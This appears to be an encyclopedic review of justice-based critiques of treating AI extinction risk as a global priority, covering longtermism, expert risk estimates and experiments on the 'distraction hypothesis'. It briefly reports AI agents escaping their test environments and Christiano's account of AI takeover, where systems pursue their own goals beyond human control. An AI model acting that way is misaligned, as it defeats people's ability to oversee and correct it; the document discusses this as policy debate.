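# Distributive Justice Critiques of Prioritizing Extinction Risk from AI

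## What the dispute is about

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about artificial intelligence (AI). The *Statement on AI Risk* says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind present-day AI, signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), though no leader of Meta did.

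Some critics object to this priority on grounds of justice. They argue that pandemics and job loss mostly harm poorer people, and that those who worry first about extinction take these losses less seriously. Defenders answer that extinction would kill the poor as well. Since the signatories rank pandemics alongside extinction, much of the dispute depends on what calling something a "priority" commits anyone to.

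Prioritizing extinction risk can mean giving it more attention, money or legal effort. Money involves the clearest trade-off, because a dollar granted to one cause cannot go to another. The effect on attention is less clear, since people who start to worry about one danger from AI may worry less about the others, or more. Legislators have limited time, but a single law, such as a duty to test AI systems before release, might guard against both extinction and fraud. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, asked for the "same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. In the same press release, the Center called it crucial to address the harms AI was already causing.

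Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two computer scientists, used the word "priority" more strictly. They wrote that global priorities should be the most important and most urgent problems facing humanity, and they doubted that extinction from AI was urgent. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among the signatories should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger was further off, as they thought most signatories believed, then harms already under way deserved more weight.

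### Extinction risk and existential risk

Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies and no descendants follow. Existential risk is a wider category, which Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Writers on AI usually apply this definition to humanity instead of Earth-originating intelligent life. As Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

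The wider term, existential risk, matters here for two reasons. First, many of the people who fear AI most are afraid of losing control to it, which some humans might survive. Second, extinction would kill everyone, but a permanent loss of humanity's potential can benefit some people. For example, a dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would still have a ruling class. Questions about who bears the loss therefore arise within the category of existential risk, as well as in comparisons between existential risk and other problems.

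Bostrom contrasted existential risks with "endurable" ones, from which humanity as a whole could recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years. He denied that calling such disasters endurable made them acceptable, and added that they might be a "local terminal risk" for persecuted ethnic groups and for many individuals. A critic concerned with justice can start from that last remark. An event that humanity survives may be the end of the world for a particular people, and ranking risks by their effects on the whole species gives that fact no special weight.

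Many people who prioritize existential risk hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. If the future could contain far more people than the present, even a small reduction in the chance of losing that future has a large expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). People who aren't longtermists can also fear extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive.

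### Four ways to rank a distribution

Distributive justice is the part of ethics concerned with how people should share benefits, burdens and risks. Its main principles are easiest to tell apart with a numerical example. Suppose a rich person scores 49 on some scale of well-being, a poor person scores 9, and a government must choose between three policies.

| | Rich person | Poor person | Sum | Gap | Sum of square roots |
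|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49 | 9 | 58 | 40 | 10 |
| Policy A | 100 | 9 | 109 | 91 | 13 |
| Policy B | 64 | 36 | 100 | 28 | 14 |
| Policy C | 49 | 40 | 89 | 9 | 13.3 |

A utilitarian wants the largest sum, and so ranks the policies A, B, C from best to worst. The simplest kind of egalitarian ranks them in the reverse order, because they want the smallest gap.

A prioritarian holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to build that in is to add up the square roots of each person's level. Raising the poor person from 9 to 16 then adds one to the total, and so does raising the rich person from 49 to 64, though the first takes 7 units and the second takes 15. The prioritarian ranking is then B, C, A. This ranking depends on how much extra weight the poor person gets. A comes first again if the extra weight is very small, and C comes first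 if it is so large that only the worse-off person counts.

A sufficientarian asks whether everyone has enough. If enough means 30, policies B and C both pass and A fails, however large its total.

The scale measures well-being, not money. A utilitarian handing out cash would often favour the poor person anyway, because the same sum usually does more for someone who has little. A prioritarian would also give extra weight to that person's gain in well-being.

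In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) use the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life and bodily health, and holds that justice requires everyone to reach a threshold in each. Sahebi and Formosa argue that AI makes those thresholds harder to reach worldwide, and they point to mining and badly paid, sometimes traumatic work in low- to middle-income countries. Their argument is sufficientarian in structure, so raising the world's total well-being would not answer it if some people remained below a threshold.

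The table is a poor model of the choice about extinction risk. It treats the results of each policy as certain, but the real choice requires weighing a disputed chance that everyone dies against harms that poorer people already suffer. Both people in the table also exist whichever policy is chosen, whereas extinction would prevent later people from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether that counts as a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the good lives an outcome contains count regardless of who lives them.

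### Three complaints that often travel together

The question "Whose catastrophe?" can be about who gets help (the distributive complaint), whose knowledge counts (the epistemic complaint) or who decides (the procedural complaint). Lazar and colleagues made all three complaints in one short essay. They wrote that AI was sure to worsen inequality, that groups missing from the list of signatories had long warned of AI's dangers to society but received less attention, and that nobody had asked whether a democratic majority wanted such systems.

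The procedural and distributive complaints need separate answers. If a world assembly with delegates from every country voted to spend its whole budget on preventing extinction, the decision would meet the procedural complaint but might not meet the distributive one. The reverse would be true if a billionaire decided alone to spend a fortune on malaria nets.

All three often concern the Global South, meaning the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, taken as a political group. Sahebi and Formosa refer instead to low- to middle-income countries, and warn against treating them as alike. On procedure, they argue that the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China write AI rules that bind everyone in practice, while other nations have had little or no say.

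On the epistemic side, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate and do not represent the field. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer, and 7.1% named the impact on jobs.

That 3% is weaker evidence than it looks. A researcher can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about something more likely. Only 3.8% named inequality by the same count, although a large majority, when asked directly, worried that AI's harms and benefits would fall unequally. The answers also date from the summer of 2024, well before the latest systems. The survey is also open to the complaint it is used to support, since it ran only in English and 17% of respondents worked in low- and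 middle-income countries. China and India accounted for 60% of those, so fewer than 300 respondents worked in all the other low- and middle-income countries combined.

### What experts believed in late 2026

The strength of the distributive complaint depends partly on how likely AI is to cause extinction. If the chance were close to zero, money spent on preventing it would be wasted, and the complaint would be easy to make. The complaint is harder to make if the chance is high, because the poor have as much to lose as anyone.

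Some leading researchers think the risk is high. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, and of roughly even odds if development continues as fast as possible. Hinton, who spoke before him, gave a similarly chilling message, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). A few days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

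Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many would die, and he would call the result terrible even if nobody did, because it would end human self-determination. So these are figures for existential risk, and the chance of extinction alone must be lower. They also bear on the dilemma from 2023, since Christiano does not think the danger is far off. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft, though he admits that few people share this view. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

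Surveys give lower figures and a very wide spread. In 2023 an expert survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the answers of 1,321 of them and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. (The 10% in Kauk's title comes from language models, whose answers Kauk thinks likely echo their training data.)

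In a more recent panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated in May and June the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median was 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For the years up to 2030, it was 1% even with rapid progress. That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's figure for a single year, although a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. Such a catastrophe would leave most people alive, so who died would be a question of distributive justice.

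*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a still lower threshold for catastrophe. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would count, for example, so a purely financial disaster could qualify. The study asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Without new precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Inequality and unemployment was one of five risks that stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical countermeasures. They judged users and the general public the most exposed, and developers and governments the most responsible. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, added in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess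 risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that the public has limited power to reduce the harm it bears.

Others reject this line of thought. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe that range from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to "effectively zero", by Yann LeCun. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He said that recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments showed bad engineering and were preventable. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan, interviewed by Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, called superintelligence a science-fiction term and thought its dominance in discussions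 of AI was very harmful. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI carries many real risks but holds that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse.

### The positions and the points at issue

The first justice critique, which is close to Marcus's charge, is that concern about extinction comes at the expense of people AI is harming now. Other critics go further and ask whose catastrophes count, since some peoples have already lived through the destruction of their world. Defenders of prioritizing extinction risk reply that extinction would be worse than any other disaster and that few people work to prevent it. A third group rejects the choice between preventing extinction and pursuing justice. They argue that an AI catastrophe would itself be a global injustice, because a few companies and states impose the risk on everyone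 else.

These camps disagree about values and about facts. The ethical disputes are over how to weigh deaths now against future lives that would never begin, and whether priority to the worst off is a reason for or against building powerful AI quickly, given what it might do for the poor. The factual disputes are over how pandemic deaths and job losses are distributed between rich and poor countries, how much money goes to each cause, and whether the critics interpret those sums correctly.

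## Critics who say extinction risk draws concern away from people alive now

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and four colleagues published the fullest version of this critique, *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They liken the alarm about AI to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare decides that the earth is ending, and the other animals join it in a stampede that nearly carries them into the sea. They don't deny that AI could destroy humanity. They want people to take that danger seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns", and they argue that focus on it now pushes those concerns aside. They use "X-Risk" in Bostrom's wide sense, so their complaint covers every existential catastrophe and not only extinction.

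### Who raises the alarm and who goes without

Many of the loudest warnings come from people who run AI companies. Jecker and colleagues argue that relying on these people for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest, because they profit from AI. The conflict can also be non-financial. Most of the powerful companies are in rich Western countries, and Jecker and colleagues suspect that the companies' leaders unknowingly absorb the worries common there. They cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which no African or South American country appeared.

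A conflict of interest is a reason to check what someone says, but it doesn't show whether they are overstating or understating a danger. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. A company head who says that AI might kill everyone breaks that pattern. Critics reply that a warning can also be an advertisement. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, argues that such talk hypes the companies' work "well beyond its current capacity". That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, who left Google mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, or from academics with nothing to sell who signed the 2023 statement.

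Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the time and money available. According to Jecker and colleagues, the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found both, concedes that longtermism endorses moving resources away from helping the global poor and towards preventing existential catastrophe. They quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's sarcastic version of the same reasoning: "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?"

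Critics also argue that a theory which tells people to maximise the good can justify sacrificing the rights of people alive now to a distant goal. This is an objection to the theory, which a person can reject and still fear extinction. The complaint that concern about extinction takes money away from malaria nets is a factual one, and checking it requires financial accounts that show how much money has actually moved.

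### People who never exist

Jecker and colleagues reject MacAskill's comparison of longtermists to abolitionists and feminists, whom people still thank long after their deaths. They argue that abolitionists and feminists helped the next generation by fighting the injustices of their own time and place, whereas longtermists hope to help people in the distant future by making sure that they exist at all. If AI ends humanity first, they say, those people "are not wronged by never having existed".

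This objection succeeds against anyone whose whole case rests on the number of future lives. It doesn't answer the case based on people alive when extinction happens, since whoever caused their deaths would wrong each of them in the ordinary way. Jecker and colleagues also can't mean that the future counts for nothing, since they hope for solidarity between generations and complain that the world does little about climate change.

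### Proportion between great risks

The proportionality argument compares AI with other dangers that might become existential risks, such as drug-resistant infections, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and climate change. Jecker and colleagues find it plausible that these are at least as likely as AI to become existential risks. If so, the world's response to AI should be in proportion to its response to them, and it would be inconsistent to halt AI development while doing little about nuclear weapons or antimicrobial resistance. Jecker and colleagues also note that the risks interact. AI might speed up climate science, for instance, or raise emissions because more powerful systems use more energy. They think the best policies would reduce several risks at once, and they suggest building solidarity and shared institutions between countries.

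The argument depends mostly on the assumption about likelihood, and the paper gives no figures for it. Longtermists reject this assumption. MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord rank AI and engineered pathogens above climate change because they think these are more likely to cause extinction.

The paper also warns of weapons that could kill millions and of weather that could "annihilate entire communities", which are terrible events but not existential ones by Bostrom's definition. So the argument ends up comparing a chance of losing everyone with a chance, perhaps a much larger one, of losing a great many people. Someone concerned with justice may well think the second deserves as much effort, but that needs a separate argument, because an appeal to proportion between existential risks doesn't cover risks that aren't existential.

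Even if the assumption holds, governments could correct the imbalance by doing more about nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections instead of less about AI. The one-sentence 2023 statement on AI risk is consistent with this approach, since it listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. Price's rule is a good answer to critics who dismiss AI risk because its probability is uncertain. It is less useful against Jecker and colleagues, who don't want to ignore the risk. A government that accepts the rule still has to decide how to divide its budget among several dangers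 that are each too serious to ignore.

### Harms already happening

The last part of the case concerns harms that already exist. Jecker and colleagues list biased algorithms, false statements that AI models present as fact, the displacement of human creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. They cite a study in which GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. They also describe a less visible harm, the exclusion of people who generate little data. In 2018 the World Economic Forum reported that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, generated none. AI systems trained on such data will fit Americans better than Mozambicans.

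In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a shorter companion piece, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that these harms drop out of view because catastrophe "sells too well" and algorithmic bias looks trifling next to annihilation. They hold that people living now should be able to lead minimally good lives and that societies should correct global imbalances of wealth and power, which is close to the sufficientarian position.

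Only part of their list is about distributive justice. Biased medical advice and missing data do harm people who already have less. But another of their examples is an American lawyer who was fined $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and he was not among the worst off. They discuss lost work mainly among artists and writers, and say little about clerks or call-centre staff in poorer countries.

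The critics expect defenders to answer that such harms are, in Bostrom's phrase, insignificant "in the big picture of things". They reply that many people still find these harms troubling, and cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58% worried about entrenched bias and 55% about easier fraud. However, the poll was about the use of AI in science, so it can't show how those scientists would have ranked extinction.

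The paper sorts the whole field into four kinds of risk and benefit, each with its own recommendation.

| Example | From AI? | Existential? | What Jecker and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that wipes out humanity | Yes | Yes | Take it seriously, without assuming that longtermism is the best response, and consider distributive and epistemic justice |
| Nuclear weapons, antimicrobial resistance, pandemics, climate change | No, though AI may ease or worsen them | Yes | Take them seriously, study how they interact, and foster international solidarity |
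| Bias, false output, displaced creative work, misinformation, lost privacy | Yes | No | Attend to the effects on vulnerable and marginalised groups, and develop robust governance |
| Great benefits, such as faster drug development and green technology | Yes | No | Weigh them against the risks |

The fourth row covers what people would lose if AI arrived later, which concerns how fast AI arrives more than where attention goes. The table also omits harms that are neither existential nor due to AI, such as malaria, extreme poverty, and any pandemic that humanity is sure to survive. According to the paper itself, these are the problems from which longtermism draws resources away.

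### The exchange in the journal

In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, one of several commentaries on the paper, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) share the worry about "strong" longtermism, which puts the needs of future people before those of people alive now. Taken to the extreme, they write, this view could permit or even require neglecting large parts of today's humanity for the sake of people who might exist later. But they don't want bioethics to ignore the future either, and they propose a "multigenerational" bioethics that serves both present and future people and draws on several ethical traditions.

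Two of them had also taken part in research on whether concern for future people competes with concern for people alive now. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, reanalysed one existing study and ran five new ones, with 4,032 participants in all. People whose questionnaire answers identified them as longtermists also showed more moral concern than others for outgroups alive today, according to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, which later reviewed the findings. This counts against the view that longtermists are indifferent to the living. However, the finding is a correlation among survey respondents, who didn't have to give anything up to express moral concern. A foundation officer could care more than average about everyone and still send the whole budget to one cause.

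Other commentators argued that existential risk attracts a great deal of attention, but not the money and practical effort to match. They saw no sign that it was taking resources from other AI risks, and suggested that ethicists use the attention to interest people in AI ethics as a whole. This tactic is sensible only if people who pay attention to extinction risk go on to pay attention to other dangers from AI.

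Tumilty sided with Jecker and colleagues. The "sleight of hand" in Tumilty's title is a calculation in which abstract and uncertain benefits to an unlimited number of future people outweigh concrete harms to people alive now. Tumilty adds that the result often serves the status, power and profits of those who make the calculation. Jecker and colleagues replied to their commentators in December 2024 with *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)*, a title that repeats the charge of distraction.

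### Institutions left alone

Srinivasan sees effective altruism as a conservative movement that leaves everything just as it is. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), by the moral philosopher Alice Crary, is the most sustained attack of this kind. Crary wrote it a few months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been one of the movement's biggest funders, and she thinks the scandal was a symptom of problems in the movement itself. Effective altruists judge single interventions, such as a medical or educational programme, by their measured effect on well-being. Crary argues that nobody can recognise the wrongs that anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements fight by using this method, because understanding those wrongs requires knowledge of history and of how institutions keep people down. In her view, longtermists inherit the method, and the vast number of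 future people they consider then obscures present wrongs altogether.

Climate change is her main example. Ord and MacAskill treat it as less pressing than AI because they doubt that it will directly cause extinction, although it is already killing and displacing people, disproportionately those from racialised and Indigenous groups. When they discuss remedies, she says, they consider only those that fit existing economic arrangements, such as clean energy and agreements to cut emissions.

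Crary and Jecker's group want different things. The malaria-net complaint rests on the assumption that concern about extinction risk displaces efficient aid to the poor, so a donor could meet it by buying nets. That would not satisfy Crary, who thinks effective altruism itself draws money away from movements for social change. She rejects the proposal of Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired effective altruism, that it should go back to relieving poverty in the present.

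Some effective altruists reply that nothing in principle stops them from evaluating a protest movement as they would a vaccine. Crary answers that their detached standpoint hides the injustice such a movement fights. She may be right about the method, but the conclusion about extinction risk doesn't follow as easily. Much of the campaigning about AI since 2023 has asked governments to restrain some of the world's richest companies, and that demand does seem to threaten existing institutions.

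### A limited pool of worry

None of these critics explains in much detail why concern for one danger would reduce concern for another, but Agar and Vilaça (2025) offer a mechanism in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry, so worrying about something new leaves them less worry for other things. They add that some threats, like some animals, have charisma. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger but hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Similarly, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films grips people's imagination in a way that climate change doesn't.

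Agar and Vilaça argue that focusing on extinction risk hurts the poor because it draws attention away from the duller threats that harm them. They write that the greatest harms of climate change seem to fall mainly on poorer people, while the rich world notices bad weather and turbulence on flights. They mention workers displaced by AI as another group that is harmed. They also say pandemics have become "anti-charismatic" because nobody who lived through the COVID-19 lockdowns wants to think about pandemics again.

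Agar and Vilaça base their argument on a distinction between two kinds of reasons for worrying more about a threat. New evidence about the threat is an intrinsic reason, and a successful film is an extrinsic one. They suspect that films have inflated the fear of superintelligent AI, but they say they offer no estimate of how much worry it deserves. Without one, they can't show that people worry too much. By their own distinction, some of the recent growth in concern is also legitimate, because the cases in which AI agents have escaped their test environments are, unlike *Terminator 2*, evidence about the threat, however one interprets them.

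The limit on how much people can worry about also constrains a society less than it constrains a person. Agar and Vilaça accept that people can divide up the worrying, so someone absorbed in cancer research may leave climate change to others. In a population of 8.1 billion, several thousand people can think mainly about AI while others attend to other problems. The limit becomes a problem when the same few people, such as a cabinet or a foundation's board, have to worry about everything.

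### Testing the distraction hypothesis on the public

An essay in Undark argues that people can in theory attend to both long-term and immediate dangers, but that money and attention are finite, as the Center for AI Safety seemed to admit by using the word "priority". The claim that attention to extinction risk reduces concern for AI's present harms is empirical, and is usually called the distraction hypothesis.

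Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim directly in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't fit them to the results afterwards. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

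Each experiment had four groups. Three read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between groups. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

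In Study 1, people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
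| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and Hoes and Gilardi corrected theirs for testing many hypotheses at once. Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction from what the critics predict, though only the first is clearly different from zero.

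The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in how serious people thought the immediate harms would be, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 didn't reproduce the drop, and its figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But it wasn't an exact repeat of Study 2, where half the participants were British and each rated one statement about each kind of outcome. Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated all the statements. Jecker and colleagues fear that catastrophe makes other harms look smaller by comparison, and that possibility deserves another test.

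On the whole, the experiments count against the simple form of the hypothesis. People considered immediate harms likelier than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. But a rating scale doesn't force anyone to choose, since a worried person can rate both dangers highly. If people can only worry so much, that would show when they rank problems or divide up money. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings, petition signatures and views on other social issues in their earlier studies, but the article's test of distraction uses only the three ratings. Those ratings cover AI's own harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so they don't measure whether fear of AI reduces concern about malaria or the climate. Participants also read only five headlines on one afternoon, which is little exposure compared with years of news.

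*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, reaches much the same conclusion. The experiments are evidence against the claim that extinction risk draws individuals' concern away from people alive now, but they don't settle how it affects funding, expertise, regulation and institutional agendas.

### Policy and the "Distraction Argument"

Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the critics' reasoning as an explicit argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Another premise is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms. For each effect, the authors ask whether it is happening,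 whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

They find that most of the claimed links are missing. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. On legislation, they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed the one that dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, a developer who removes biased and toxic material from training data is working on a present harm but may be doing nothing about an existential one.

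This work is careful, but its evidence is a short list of mostly American examples from 2023 and 2024. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk. Readers ought to know this by the standard Jecker and colleagues apply to company heads.

Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald's 2023 survey of the evidence, made just after coverage of extinction surged. Grunewald looked at policy, online searches, the social-media followings of prominent critics, grants, and the parallel case of environmentalism. Searches for well-known critics of present-day AI and their organisations stayed about level or rose after the surge. A simple statistical model linked interest in existential risk to slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects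 were indistinguishable from zero. Grunewald rightly called each strand of evidence weak. Interest in everything to do with AI was growing at the time, which could have hidden a real loss of attention to present-day harms.

Grunewald did count one event in the critics' favour, the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming and not local air pollution. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the distribution of AI's burdens and benefits between rich and poor countries is just as international, and no single government can settle it.

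### Legislators, newspapers and poorer countries

Concern about extinction from AI has reached lawmakers and donors. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, lists the British summit, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute. It also holds that interest on this scale calls for a correspondingly strong argument. The critics' claim, however, also requires that something else lost attention as a result.

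In American politics, hopes of economic growth seem to do more than talk of extinction to draw attention away from AI's present harms. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees consistently gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, and their discussion of risks was often cursory. At the federal level, the Trump administration has been dismantling Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation. This evidence does not rule out that talk of extinction also distracts from present harms.

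News coverage doesn't fit the critics' account very well either. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release about Jecker's paper, accuses industry leaders and celebrities of "monopolizing global discourse" about AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of six categories, societal risks came first, existential risks fifth and environmental risks last. The low ranking of environmental risks might give Agar and Vilaça some support. But the study covered only outlets that publish in English, and it gave an impact the same weight whether it appeared in a front-page interview with Hinton or a paragraph on page twelve. *Informing AI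 Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found that journalists stress tangible social harms more than the research literature does.

How "AI safety" is defined could also draw concern away from people alive now, an effect that experiments with headlines would not detect. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against reserving the term for catastrophes from future systems. Under that narrower definition, governments that consult safety experts would hear only from people who study those catastrophes, and companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. However, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* considers extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but grants that discussing it draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, though the discussion may backfire.

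Evidence from poorer countries is the thinnest, and it mostly answers other questions. In *Will AI Take My Job?*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed four rounds of a regional survey, conducted between 2017 and 2023, with more than 48,000 respondents in 16 Latin American countries. Fear of losing work to AI and robots peaked in 2018. Talk of extinction can't explain the later decline, which began years before such talk surged in 2023. The survey also can't show what effect that talk has had since. Repeating Hoes and Gilardi's experiment in Brazil or Nigeria would be fairly cheap, and it would test the hypothesis on some of the people whose losses the critics have in mind.

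## Critics who ask whose catastrophe counts

Some critics object to how researchers define an existential risk, and would do so even if talk of extinction distracted nobody. The usual definitions concern humanity as a whole, so even the complete destruction of one people or way of life doesn't qualify. These critics think the definitions reflect the fears of people in rich countries and leave out losses that others have already suffered.

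After Hinton left Google in 2023, he told CNN that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) cites the remark in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* as an example of the common habit of sorting AI's dangers into existential and social ones. People usually sort them by how far the harm spreads and whether civilisation could recover.

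### How the field defines its subject

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticizes the definition in detail. Cremer and Kemp, who were then working at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study existential risk, argued that the field's founding ideas rest on a moral outlook few people share, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, and transhumanism, which sees value in technologically enhanced forms of life.

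They compare three definitions of an existential catastrophe: a later version of Bostrom's, Ord's ("the destruction of humanity's longterm potential"), and the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They say that in all three, the tragedy is the loss of future value, not the suffering or death of living people. Bostrom once described the great disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

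Bostrom's later scheme defines existential catastrophes in relation to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity can fail by dying out before reaching it, never reaching it, reaching it in an irredeemably flawed way, or coming to ruin afterwards. Under this scheme, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would refuse to put these in the same category, though they admit that researchers have done few surveys on such questions.

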